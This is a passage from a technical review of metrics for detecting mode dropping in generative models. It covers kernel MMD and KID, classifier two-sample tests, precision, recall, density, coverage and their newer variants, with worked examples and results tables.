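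Bischoff and colleagues explain the formula through features. A kernel takes the dot product of two examples' feature vectors, φ(x) · φ(y), and the MMD is the distance between the average real and the average generated feature vector. For one-dimensional data, using φ(x) = x compares only the means. Adding x² as a second feature also distinguishes distributions that have the same mean but different variances. With some kernels, called characteristic kernels, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

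### Why an unbiased estimate can have little power

The usual estimator averages the kernel over all pairs in the samples, except pairs that match an example with itself. This makes it unbiased at any sample size, and individual estimates can be negative. Bińkowski and colleagues used it to compare the training and test images of CIFAR-10. The kernel distance was close to 0 with 2,000 images from each set, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000.

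However, *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that the estimator removes the bias but not the variance. Variance affects a calibrated test even though bias does not, and an unbiased estimate can still vary widely relative to the signal.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced, shows the problem. It is the MMD² between Inception features with the cubic kernel (1 + x·y/d)³, where d is the number of features. Expanding the cube, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski obtain an exact formula:

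KID = (3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖².

Δμ is the difference between the real and generated means. M₂ contains the average product of every pair of features, and M₃ contains the average product of every three. Each squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between real and generated entries. KID therefore responds to differences in covariance and skewness as well as in the mean, but it gives covariance and skewness much smaller weights.

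The values below are for a generator that omits B, which holds 1% of the data, in the two-cluster example with 2,048 features and A centred at zero. The scatter is the standard deviation for a perfect generator, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated examples.

| Part of KID | Value with B omitted (millionths) | Scatter (millionths) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Second moments | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
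| Third moments | 0.02 | 0.002 | 8.3 |
| Total | 15.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

A missing mode changes all three terms of KID (the mean, second moment and third moment), but about 95% of the total comes from the mean. In the Fréchet distance, 94% came from the lost variance. The second or third moment alone would be better evidence of the loss, but KID adds them to a mean term whose scatter is larger than either signal.

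A calibrated test on the total would detect the omission about 98% of the time. If B holds only 0.1% of the data, the signal is a hundred times smaller, and the power is barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

The common practice of averaging KID over small subsets weakens the test further. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend it because comparing all pairs is slow for large samples, and they used subsets of 1,000. Splitting 50,000 examples a side into 50 such subsets uses only 2% of the pairs and makes the scatter of the estimate seven times as large. The estimate is still unbiased, but the power for the 1% cluster falls from 98% to about 14%.

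The split between the three parts also depends on the position and scale of the features, because the moments are not centred. For VGGish audio embeddings, x·y/d is typically around 20,000, so the 1 in the kernel is negligible and practically only the third-moment part remains.

### Gaussian kernels

Two newer metrics use the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is characteristic. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) apply it to CLIP embeddings of images to get CMMD. In *KAD*, Chung and colleagues (2025) apply it to audio embeddings to get the Kernel Audio Distance. Both papers present their metric as reliable with fewer samples than a Fréchet distance needs. The choice of embedding still matters. *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on synthetic radiology images, notes that KID shares FID's mismatch with medical data because it uses the same network, and that CLIP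 was also trained on natural images.

The bandwidth σ sets the distance at which two examples stop counting as similar. No two different examples count as similar if σ is close to zero, and all of them do if it is very large. The MMD approaches zero in both cases. *SsgCaps* (2026) describes how KAD sets σ with the median heuristic, which uses the median distance between pairs of examples in the reference set.

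At wide bandwidths, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that the Gaussian MMD² is approximately ‖Δμ‖²/σ², and that differences in covariance appear only in terms of order 1/σ⁴. If two Gaussians have the same mean, the leading term is

[(difference in total variance)² + 2‖ΔΣ‖²] / 4σ⁴,

where ΔΣ is the difference between their covariance matrices. Shrinking every direction equally changes the total variance, so both parts contribute. With 2,048 equal directions, the first part is about 1,000 times the second. A rotation keeps the total variance fixed, which leaves only the second part.

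For the missing cluster, the median heuristic again gives almost a pure comparison of means, with nearly the same power as KID. A narrower bandwidth doesn't help here. Two examples from B typically lie 64 apart, and an example from A and one from B lie 64.8 apart, so a kernel that depends only on distance hardly distinguishes the two kinds of pair.

Even a change in spread can be hard to detect in high dimensions. With samples of equal size, the MMD depends on the sum of the average similarity within the real sample and the average similarity within the generated one. Chen (2026) explains in *Cursive* that a change in spread can raise one average and lower the other, so that they offset each other. In simulations with 100 examples per sample and a difference in spread that shrank as dimensions were added, the MMD's power fell substantially. A graph-based test that kept the two within-sample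 quantities separate retained nearly full power up to 30,000 dimensions. ZID, the diagnostic from *What FID Hides*, makes the same separation with kernels.

### What the default kernels detect

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured the power of these kernels on real embeddings. They used five embedding spaces: CLaMP 2 features of folk tunes, VGGish and PANNs features of audio clips, and Inception features of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. In each run they drew two separate samples of 780 from the same collection, changed one in a known way, and ran a permutation test at the 5% level. They repeated this 20 times for each change, and 50 times where the first results were intermediate.

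The basic changes were a shift of the mean by a tenth of the cloud's radius, a 10% contraction towards the mean, and a rotation that keeps the mean and total variance. The rotated sample was at least as far from the original as the shifted one in Wasserstein distance. The table gives detection rates across the embedding spaces. "Narrow Gaussian" means σ² is 0.05 times the median squared distance. The last column shows results for MMDAgg, which combines tests with many kernels and bandwidths while keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

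| Change to one sample | KAD's kernel | KID's kernel | Narrow Gaussian | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted | 100% | 100% | 90–100% | 100% (images only) |
| Rotation | 5–20% | 0–15% | 52–100% | 90–100% |
| Contraction | 100% | 0–30% | 100% | not run |
| Each cluster shrunk by 10% | 95–100% | 0–10% | 100% | 100% |
| Half the largest cluster removed, mean restored (music and audio) | 5–8% | 0–6% | 10–68% | 0–100% |
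| Half of the cluster that moves the mean least removed | 0–14% | 0–14% | 0–14% | 0–14% |

Both default kernels detected every mean shift but few rotations. They differed on the contraction in spread, which KID's kernel usually missed. KID's kernel also missed mild intra-mode collapse (fourth row), which every other configuration detected almost every time.

### Mode drops and the duplicate confound

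For the mode drops, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski divided each collection into ten clusters with k-means. Removing half of the largest cluster moved the sample mean, and the default kernels detected the loss through that movement. When the researchers shifted the sample back to its original mean, the default kernels' detection rate fell to about the false alarm rate.

Subtracting the shift is artificial, since a real generator that drops a mode usually moves the mean. The last row of the table shows results without the subtraction, for the cluster whose loss moves the mean least. No kernel detected this loss in more than 7 of 50 runs, and neither did MMDAgg. The false alarm rate in the same experiments reached 5 of 50, so most of these detections could be chance.

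These tests can miss a loss even when the samples contain clear evidence of it. The largest of ten clusters holds at least a tenth of the data, or about 78 of 780 examples, and removing half of it leaves about 39. An evaluator who had fixed the clusters in advance and counted the examples in the largest one would detect the difference about 98% of the time.

The wide ranges in the fifth row come from differences between embeddings. MMDAgg detected the mean-restored drop in all 50 runs with PANNs, 24 of 50 with CLaMP 2 and none of 20 with VGGish. These figures, like the rest of the table, use samples in which unused examples replaced the deleted ones. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski had first refilled the sample by drawing again from the remaining examples, which made 8% to 10% of the sample duplicates. With VGGish, MMDAgg then appeared to detect the missing mode in 50 of 50 runs, but it also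 rejected equality in every run when the sample contained the duplicates and no mode was missing. Simulating mode dropping by resampling the remaining data therefore risks measuring sensitivity to duplicates rather than to the missing mode.

The order of the data can cause a similar error. On a corpus stored by genre, using the first half as the reference made every configuration reject equality in all 20 runs, although all the data were real.

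Raw metric values show the same pattern as the tests. The mean shift moved KID and KAD by 9 to 29 standard deviations relative to the noise floor, while the rotation and the mean-restored mode drop each moved them by less than one. Real generators differed from their data by 48 to 744 standard deviations, a gap that could easily hide a missing mode.

### Larger samples and other kernels

Larger samples help some default kernels more than others. On CIFAR-10 features, KAD's kernel detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 780 or 2,500 examples per side, in 17 of 20 with 5,000, and in every run with 10,000 or more. KID's kernel detected it in only 2 of 5 runs with 20,000. The narrow Gaussian kernel detected it in every run with 2,500 or more. These experiments with larger samples did not include mode drops, so they are not evidence that 10,000 examples would reveal a missing mode.

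The best kernel also depends on the embedding. In music and audio, narrow Gaussians detected nearly every rotation, but those with a bandwidth of 0.01 times the median squared distance were too narrow and missed most mean shifts as well. On CIFAR-10 features, the best single Gaussian detected the rotation only about half the time. A kernel based on the ℓ₁ distance, which adds up the absolute differences between features, detected it in all 20 runs, compared with 5 for the same kernel with Euclidean distance. Reducing the features to their main directions of variation removed this advantage.

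MMDAgg removes the need to guess the right kernel in advance, but it takes about 16 times as long to compute as a test with a single Gaussian kernel. With 10,000 examples in each sample, one test took nearly 24 minutes on a CPU, compared with 90 seconds for the single kernel.

The choice of kernel can even reverse the ranking of two generators. With VGGish features, the audio generator Stable Audio was closer to the real music than MusicGen in 19 of 20 subsamples under KAD's kernel, but MusicGen was closer in all 20 under the narrow Gaussian kernel. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski note that the data do not show which ranking is right.

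### Using average features to find the missing mode

Comparing average features can also indicate which examples are missing. In *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023) weight the real examples so that their average features match the generator's, looking for the smallest change from equal weights that achieves this. If the generator omits a class, the real examples of that class should receive weights near zero.

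They tested this on CIFAR-10, using training images from some of the ten classes in place of generated samples and the test images as real data. They estimated each class's share from the weights and measured the error with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The error was 0.14 with two classes missing, compared with 0.32 for equal weights, and 0.37 with eight missing, compared with 0.74. The method does not need class labels from the generator. A kernel version replaces the features with similarities to a set of chosen real examples. Each missing class held a tenth of the data, so the experiment does not show how well the method finds rare modes.

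### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier test learns from the data which differences matter, so the evaluator does not have to choose a kernel. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe five steps:

1. Label the real examples 0 and the same number of generated examples 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the labels.
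4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If the distributions are identical, each prediction is right with probability 1/2, so the accuracy of n predictions has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

In the two-cluster example, the best possible classifier is barely better than chance. It labels everything nearer to B as real and everything else as generated. Its accuracy is about 0.505, because it correctly labels nearly all the generated examples but only 1% of the real ones. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for power, an accuracy test at the 5% level needs about 62,000 held-out examples to detect the difference between the samples 80% of the time.

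The classifier labels 99.5% of those examples as generated, and each of these labels is about as likely to be wrong as right, so they add noise to the accuracy but almost no information. Counting only the examples that the classifier flags as real removes this noise. As in the test of a known region, five flagged examples are enough if all of them are real. The held-out examples are a fair check of the region because the classifier learned it from the training part.

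| Held-out examples needed, real and generated together | B is 1% | B is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test, 80% power | 62,000 | 6.2 million |
| Accuracy test, 95% power | 108,000 | 10.8 million |
| Count in the flagged region, 95% power | 1,840 | 18,400 |

Making B ten times rarer multiplies the first two rows by a hundred but the last row only by ten. Earlier studies of accuracy's inefficiency looked at simpler differences. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) finds that for Gaussians with different means, accuracy loses only a constant factor compared with the best test. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, put that factor at 6.3 or more in sample size for one standard classifier. For a missing mode, the factor grows as the mode gets rarer, from about 59 when B holds 1% of the data to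 about 590 when it holds 0.1%.

Another remedy is to use the classifier's probabilities instead of rounding them to a label. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses them to approximate a likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known. Bischoff and colleagues mention a simpler statistic, the average squared difference between the probability and 0.5. With the best possible classifier, B's examples would account for 99.5% of that statistic, although they make up 0.5% of the pooled data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest locating dropped modes by sorting the real examples by probability, which would put B's examples at the top.

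### When the classifier is too weak or the samples too easy to tell apart

All these figures are for a classifier that has already found the right region, which takes training data. Suppose a simple classifier scores examples along the line between the two sample means, using 2,048 features and 50,000 training examples on each side. Sampling errors tilt this line so much that the centres of A and B are only about 3.3 standard deviations apart along it, instead of 10. That is still enough, because flagging everything beyond B's centre would catch about 55 real and 5 generated examples out of 10,000 held out on each side. If B held 0.1% of the data, the separation would fall to about 0.35 and the classifier would be practically useless.

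A weak classifier can have an accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance, even when the two distributions differ greatly. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians, where the best possible accuracy in telling the two apart is 0.65. Their neural network scored about 0.5 when it had too few samples or too few hidden units. Since a developer wants a low accuracy, putting little effort into the classifier favours the generator. A useful check is to delete a known mode from real data and see whether the same classifier, with the same number of training examples, detects the loss.

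The opposite problem occurs when the samples are too easy to tell apart. If a generator shifts every feature by 0.25 standard deviations, the best possible classifier is 65% accurate with 10 independent features, 89% with 100 and over 99.9% with 1,000. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested DCGANs on raw pixels, accuracy was nearly perfect however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. A classifier that relies on such a pattern correctly labels real examples from every mode, so the missing modes do not stand out. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore classified features from a network trained on natural photographs, which reduced the artefacts' influence and allowed them to rank the generators.

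## Precision, recall, density and coverage

Suppose one generator omits cluster B, while another, trained on data without B, invents it and places 1% of its samples there. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in both cases and the Fréchet distance is about 0.18, because swapping the data and the generator changes neither distance. A single symmetric number therefore cannot distinguish these two faults, even though the generator that omits B makes only realistic samples and the one that invents B makes some that resemble nothing in its data. *The Fault in Our Metrics* gives an example with real models, in which FID ranks BigGAN, a GAN, ahead of IMM, a one-step model (6.67 against 8.11), although IMM's images are visibly more varied.

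The usual remedy is to report one score for fidelity and another for coverage. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, credit Sajjadi and colleagues (2018) with the first such pair, called precision and recall. The definition splits the data distribution P and the generator's distribution Q into a shared part μ and a remainder:

P = β·μ + (1 − β)·ν_P and Q = α·μ + (1 − α)·ν_Q.

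Precision, α, is the fraction of the generator's output that belongs to the shared part, and recall, β, is the fraction of the data that does. A generator that omits B can have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.99. The values are reversed for the generator that invents B.

Different choices of μ give different pairs of precision and recall, which together form a curve. If the generator makes B at a tenth of its proper rate, precision and recall can both be 0.991, but recall reaches 1 only if precision falls to 0.1. The curve therefore shows partial dropping. Most later metrics replace the curve with two numbers, which are easier to compare but lose some of this information. In these metrics, recall is the probability that a real example lies in the generator's support, the region where the generator can produce samples, so the generator that makes too little of B still has a recall of 1.

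### Balls around examples

The supports are unknown, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed in 2019 to approximate them with balls in an embedding. Each ball is centred on an example and reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Write r(x) for the radius around a real example x and s(y) for the radius around a generated example y. With N real and M generated examples:

- Precision is the share of generated examples that lie in at least one real ball.
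- Recall is the share of real examples x for which some generated y satisfies ‖x − y‖ ≤ s(y).
- Coverage is the share of real examples x for which some generated y satisfies ‖x − y‖ ≤ r(x).
- Density is the number of pairs in which a generated example lies in a real ball, divided by kM.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* introduced density and coverage. Coverage differs from recall only in using nearest-neighbour balls centred on real samples instead of generated ones. This matters when the generated set contains an outlier, because the outlier's ball is large and can inflate recall by enclosing many real samples.

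Suppose there are six real examples on a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 (cluster A) and at 10 and 11 (cluster B), and k = 1. The generator produces 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, all in A, and one bad sample at 20. The bad sample's nearest generated neighbour is at 2.7, so its ball has a radius of 17.3, stretching from 2.7 to 37.3. This ball contains both examples from B, and the balls around the other generated samples cover those from A, so recall is 6/6. The balls around the real examples at 10 and 11 have a radius of 1 and contain no generated samples, so coverage is 4/6.

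| Generated examples | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in A | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five in A and one at 20 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Five in A and one at 10.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adding an unrealistic sample therefore keeps recall from detecting the missing cluster. Similarly, an outlier among the real examples can make precision too high. If there were a real example at 25, the bad sample at 20 would count as realistic. Density limits the influence of the ball around any one real example, but it can exceed 1, so a density of 1.67 doesn't rule out a bad sample.

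When both samples are large and equal in size, a perfect generator has an expected coverage of 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.969 for the usual k = 5. This value, rather than 1, is the baseline for judging a coverage score.

### A mode that is thin but not gone

In the last row of the table, recall and coverage both count B as fully covered because of a single sample at 10.4, although B holds a third of the data and receives a sixth of the samples. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel et al., 2022) illustrates the general problem with an imagined dataset of orange tabby and calico cats, plus a few caracals as outliers. One model makes too many tabbies and does not cover all the modes. Another can make every kind of cat in the data but mostly makes caracals. The caracal model has perfect precision and recall, so it ranks above the tabby model, even though the tabby model is closer to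 the data.

Estimating the support with balls makes recall even less sensitive to thinning. In the harder version of the two-cluster example, 10,000 real examples include about ten from B. If the generator produces B at a tenth of the correct rate, 10,000 generated samples include about one from B. In two dimensions, that sample's nearest generated neighbours are in A, so its ball has a radius of nearly 7 and contains all ten real examples from B. Recall therefore counts all ten as covered, while coverage with k = 5 counts about four.

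Alaa and colleagues restore the information about rates by varying how much of each distribution the support covers. Their β-support is the smallest region that holds a share β of the generator's output, and β-recall is the share of real examples inside it. Similarly, α-precision is the share of generated examples inside the smallest region that holds a share α of the real data. If the two distributions match, β-recall equals β at every level. The integrated score is 1 minus twice the average gap between β-recall and β. When B has 1% of the data and the generator produces it at a tenth of that rate, ordinary recall is 1, but the exact integrated β-recall in two dimensions is about 0.991.

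Alaa and colleagues prove that both curves are ideal only if the distributions are identical. The proof applies to the exact quantities, but the practical estimate is much cruder. The method trains a neural network to pack the data into a hypersphere, then uses a single ball containing the required share of the data in place of the smallest region that contains it. In later tests by a team that included two of the method's developers, this estimate detected dropped modes poorly.

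### Six pairs of metrics put to the test

Those tests come from Räisä and colleagues, who ran six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics through 14 artificial checks with pass criteria set in advance. Both dropping checks use ten equally common Gaussian clusters in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions, with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated examples. Nine clusters disappear from the generated data, one after another in one check and together in the other. A further check starts with too few generated clusters, adds the missing ones and then adds clusters that are not in the real data. The table shows which diversity scores changed as required.

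| Score | How it treats a real example | One at a time | Nine together | Dropping, then invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Covered if inside a generated ball | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Coverage | Covered if its ball holds a generated sample | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Integrated β-recall | Compares many levels of support | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Recall cover | Covered if its ball holds several generated samples | Fail | Pass | Fail |
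| Symmetric recall | None of its own: the lower of recall and coverage | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Probabilistic recall | Estimates a chance of being covered, which falls with distance | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The pass mark is lenient when the nine clusters lose generated samples together. The score must fall by 0.2 in total, but it need not have fallen by 0.1 until 95% of the way through, when each cluster has about five generated samples instead of 100. Recall still fails the test, because balls drawn around five scattered samples can span a whole cluster.

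The leniency also weakens the case for probabilistic recall, the only score in the table with three passes. In *CADMA*'s later test with seven Gaussian clusters, probabilistic recall had the largest average error of the nine scores compared. It can fall far enough to pass while remaining much too high for most of the experiment.

Fidelity scores should not change in the two mode-dropping checks, because every generated sample is realistic. Only precision and its probabilistic version stayed constant in both checks. Density, α-precision, precision cover and symmetric precision each changed in at least one, so an evaluator using them could mistake a missing mode for a loss of realism.

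All six diversity scores failed the check labelled "mode collapse", but this check does not test whether a generator concentrates its output on a few regions. The data have two clusters, and the generator is one broad Gaussian that spans both and fills the gap between them. Räisä and colleagues allow a diversity score to stay level, since the generator still reaches all the data, or to fall, since the generator rarely produces samples where the data are dense. But they require the same response in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions, and no score met that requirement, so the result is evidence of inconsistency across dimensions. The dropping checks are better evidence about collapse, because in them the generator puts all its output in the surviving cluster.

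The scores also depend on sample size. Every score was still changing with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated examples, and many were at around 10,000. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

They anticipate the objection that such simple data are unrealistic, and reply that simple data isolate one fault at a time and have a known right answer, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder data. They concede that some checks may be flawed or irrelevant to a given application, but point out that every metric fails many of them. They also agree that an imperfect metric can be useful if its users know which faults it misses. Their reply about simple data is a convincing reason to take failures seriously, but it gives no reason to trust a pass. In the dropping checks,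 each missing cluster held at least a tenth of the data, so a pass is not evidence that a score can detect the loss of a rare mode.

### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, aim for scores that are meaningful in absolute terms. A score of 0.8 should mean that the generated set does as well as a mixture of 80% good samples and 20% noise.

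Clipped Density modifies density by limiting each real ball's radius to the median radius, so that balls around outliers do not cover distant samples. It also caps each generated sample's contribution at 1, so that high contributions from good samples cannot offset low ones from bad samples. It then divides the result by the score for real data compared with themselves, and caps the ratio at 1. In the example on the line, these changes reduce the misleading density of 1.67 to 0.83, the true share of good samples.

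Limiting the radius can greatly change a model's density. On CIFAR-10, the model RESFLOW had a density of 2.47 without clipping, the highest of the 13 models tested, and 0.00 when the radii were clipped. Without clipping, four unusual real photographs, including a nearly grey picture of a ship, had balls that each contained more than 10,000 of RESFLOW's 50,000 samples.

Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in each real ball instead of checking only whether there is one. If the ball around real example i contains nᵢ generated samples, the uncalibrated score is the average of min(nᵢ/k, 1). A perfect generator scores below 1 because some balls receive fewer than k samples by chance. Salvy and colleagues derive the expected score for any number of good samples and use it to convert the observed score into an equivalent share of good samples. The table shows this conversion for k = 5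 and large samples of equal size.

| Share of samples that are good | Coverage | Clipped Coverage, uncalibrated | Clipped Coverage, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Replacing half of the samples with noise lowers ordinary coverage by only a tenth. The same figures apply if every mode receives half or a tenth of its proper number of samples, so ordinary coverage also responds weakly to thinning.

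A generator with a calibrated score of 0.4, roughly the best that any model achieved on CIFAR-10, scores the same as a mixture of 40% perfect samples and 60% noise. Salvy and colleagues note that this equivalence concerns only the score. The generator's samples could all be slightly wrong, so the score does not mean that 60% of them are bad.

A rise in Clipped Coverage does not always mean more variety. Salvy and colleagues scored bedroom images from StyleGAN at several levels of truncation, a technique that limits variety. Moderate truncation, at 0.7, raised Clipped Coverage because more samples landed in the dense parts of the data, which had been only partly covered. At 0.5 the score fell because many real images no longer had any samples nearby. An evaluator who compared only the untruncated images with those at 0.7 would conclude that truncation had improved coverage.

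On the benchmark of Räisä and colleagues, Clipped Coverage passes 14 of the 30 criteria and ordinary coverage passes 13. Salvy and colleagues dispute one of Clipped Coverage's failures, on the check that adds invented clusters. The generator in this check always produces 1,000 samples, so with five real clusters and five invented ones, only about 500 samples fall where the data are. Räisä and colleagues expect a diversity score to stay high because the generator still produces samples in every real cluster. Salvy and colleagues argue that it should fall because each real cluster now receives half as many samples as it should.

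The disagreement is about what coverage means. If dropping means giving a region too little probability, the generator has partly dropped all five real clusters, and its score should be lower. But then fidelity and coverage are no longer separate, since adding unrealistic samples lowers both. Whether ordinary coverage passes this check is also nearly arbitrary, because its expected value falls from 0.969 to 0.869, almost exactly the largest fall that the pass mark allows.

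### When recall rises as modes disappear

Recall can even rise as modes become rarer, which is worse than barely responding to a missing mode. *The Fault in Our Metrics* shows this using real ImageNet photographs in place of generated ones, so image quality can't affect the result. The reference set has 10,000 photographs and the other set has 50,000. At first, all 1,000 classes are equally common. The researchers then raise the combined share of 100 classes from 10% to 90%, which leaves the other 900 classes with a ninth of their proper share.

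| Share of the 100 favoured classes | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (as in the data) | 0.76 | 0.711 |
| 50% | 7.72 | 0.712 |
| 90% | 26.64 | 0.740 |

Recall improves slightly as most of the classes become rare. This is probably because photographs from those classes are further apart, so their balls grow and contain more of the reference set.

Removing classes altogether lowers recall, as expected. Recall fell from 0.711 with all 1,000 classes to 0.558 with 500 and 0.362 with 100. With only a tenth of the classes left, recall was still about half its original value.

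*M3-Score*, which proposes a set of metrics for radiology images, reports a similar reversal on brain scans. As modes were progressively dropped, recall rose at every one of the 12 layers of a network trained on medical images. The paper attributes this to recall's radii, which come from the shrinking generated set. A coverage score with radii from the real set fell steadily at all 12 layers, as it should. The reversal therefore comes from how recall sets its radii, and choosing a different layer would not have prevented it.

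*M3-Score* also shows why a coverage value needs a baseline from real data. Its introduction reports that a diffusion model covered only 38% of the real distribution, while its abstract gives the same figure for a second set of real scans, from different patients. If the abstract is right, even real data scores 38%, so the figure is not evidence of missing modes.

Repeated samples cause the opposite error. In another test, *The Fault in Our Metrics* used a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs containing only 10,000 different ones, each repeated five times. Recall with k = 3 fell from 0.713 to exactly 0, because every photograph's three nearest neighbours were copies of itself and its ball had a radius of zero. All 1,000 classes were still present in equal numbers. A recall of 0 can therefore result from repeated samples, even when a generator covers every class.

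### Matching samples and measuring distances

Both *CADMA* and *The Fault in Our Metrics* propose a replacement for the ball test. CADMA keeps the balls around the real examples, with each radius capped at the average radius, but lets each generated sample cover only one real example. Its coverage score is the share of real examples matched in the largest possible set of one-to-one matches. On the line, one sample at 10.4 can cover both real examples from B under the ordinary rule but only one under CADMA's, so the score falls from 1 to 0.83.

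The researchers compared CADMA with eight earlier diversity scores in four experiments, two with Gaussian clusters and two with CIFAR-10 photographs. They either moved samples from most modes into one or replaced them with outliers. The average errors were:

| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| CADMA | 0.027 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.035 |
| Recall cover | 0.093 |
| TopR (support estimated from the data's topology) | 0.135 |
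| Probabilistic recall | 0.174 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.191 |
| Coverage | 0.209 |
| Recall | 0.213 |
| β-recall | 0.355 |

This ranking depends partly on how the correct score is defined. The researchers measured error against the share of real examples that still have a generated counterpart, which is what one-to-one matching estimates. Support-based recall should not track this share, because a mode that the generator produces less often is still within its support. The comparison is more informative about Clipped Coverage, which had nearly as low an error even though the developers of a rival metric designed the test.

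CADMA's coverage score can also mislead when read without its companion scores. Stein and colleagues found that strong guidance narrows the variety within a class, yet raising the guidance of the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 from 1.5 to 4 on ImageNet increased coverage from 0.786 to 0.826. The collapse score, which counts surplus samples in regions with real data, rose from 0.042 to 0.145.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* uses average distances instead of balls. Its Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real example to the nearest generated one, and its Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated example to the nearest real one. Lower values are better for both. When the researchers shifted most of the ImageNet photographs into 100 classes, Chamfer-Coverage rose steadily from 10.09 to 11.14. When they removed all but 100 classes, it rose to 12.99. Chamfer-Fidelity hardly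 changed in either test.

The average depends on how far away the missing examples are. In the two-dimensional version of the two-cluster example, with 10,000 samples on each side, omitting B raises Chamfer-Coverage from about 0.025 to 0.09 if B has 1% of the data. If B has 0.1%, the score rises to about 0.03, which is still a clear change because the score varies very little. However, outliers can affect the average without limit. One corrupted reference image at a distance of 65 would add as much as the ten examples missing from B in the 0.1% case.

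Chamfer-Coverage also depends on how many samples the evaluator draws. When real photographs were used as the generated set, the score improved from 10.57 with 10,000 photographs to 9.56 with 50,000, while recall stayed near 0.5. The researchers consider this an advantage because a denser sample leaves fewer gaps. Räisä and colleagues instead require a score to stabilize as the generated sample grows. Their requirement is better for judging a generator, since drawing more samples does not change what the generator can produce. Evaluators who use Chamfer-Coverage should therefore fix the sample size and compare the result with a real-data baseline of the same size.

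### Planted drops and rare modes

Most of the evidence for these scores comes from the people who proposed them, who usually remove some modes from real or simulated data and check that their score falls. These tests are useful because the right answer is known, but they are easier than real evaluations. The two sets match perfectly apart from the missing modes, and each mode usually holds at least a tenth of the data. The scores often disagree on the output of trained models. *The Fault in Our Metrics* reports a higher recall for one-step IMM than for DiT-XL/2 with 250 steps (0.38 against 0.35), but a much worse Chamfer-Coverage (59.99 against 53.91). Salvy and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct values for trained models, so such comparisons cannot show which metric is better.

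An appendix by Salvy and colleagues tests a rare mode. The real and generated sets each contain 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from eight classes, and the researchers gradually add trucks to the real set only. Clipped Coverage falls as the trucks increase, while Clipped Density stays level, as it should. According to the paper, the smallest share of trucks that lowers Clipped Coverage is 0.00125% of the real set. That would be a quarter of one photograph, so the percentages are probably fractions printed with a percent sign. The smallest share would then be 0.125%, or about 25 trucks, and the largest would be 12.5%, which matches the stated maximum of 2,500 trucks.

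Missing 25 trucks should lower the calibrated score by only about 0.001. On ImageNet, Salvy and colleagues found that the score had a standard deviation of up to 0.008 across subsets of 50,000 photographs. The fall is visible in their experiment because only the trucks change from one step to the next. An evaluator with a single generated set and a single score could not distinguish a fall this small from chance.

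The same conclusion holds for ordinary coverage in the two-cluster example. In two dimensions, with k = 5 and 10,000 examples in each sample, omitting B lowers the expected score from 0.969 to 0.960 if B has 1% of the data. If B has 0.1%, the score falls by only 0.001, which is less than the variation of about 0.002 expected by chance. The individual results are more informative than the average, because every real example from B has an empty ball, compared with about 3% of examples elsewhere.

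In high dimensions, even the individual results can be wrong. All the scores Räisä and colleagues tested failed a check in which the real and generated data were six standard deviations apart in one coordinate and identical in up to 1,000 others. The same problem arises in the two-cluster example with 1,000 dimensions. If B has 1% of the data, on average more than half of the five nearest real neighbours of an example from B come from A, because A has 99 times as many examples. The ball around that example is therefore wide enough to contain generated samples from A. Coverage would count about nine in ten of the real examples from B as covered, even though the generator never produces any.

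## Loss of variety in language models

The metrics described so far compare a generator with a single reference set. A language model has a separate distribution of answers for every prompt, and for most prompts nobody has collected enough human answers to serve as a reference. The right amount of variety also differs between prompts. A question about the capital of France should get one answer, while a request for a story could get thousands.

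One advantage of text is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a given answer to get its exact probability, even if the answer is too rare to turn up in a sample. For example, an answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of about one in a million.

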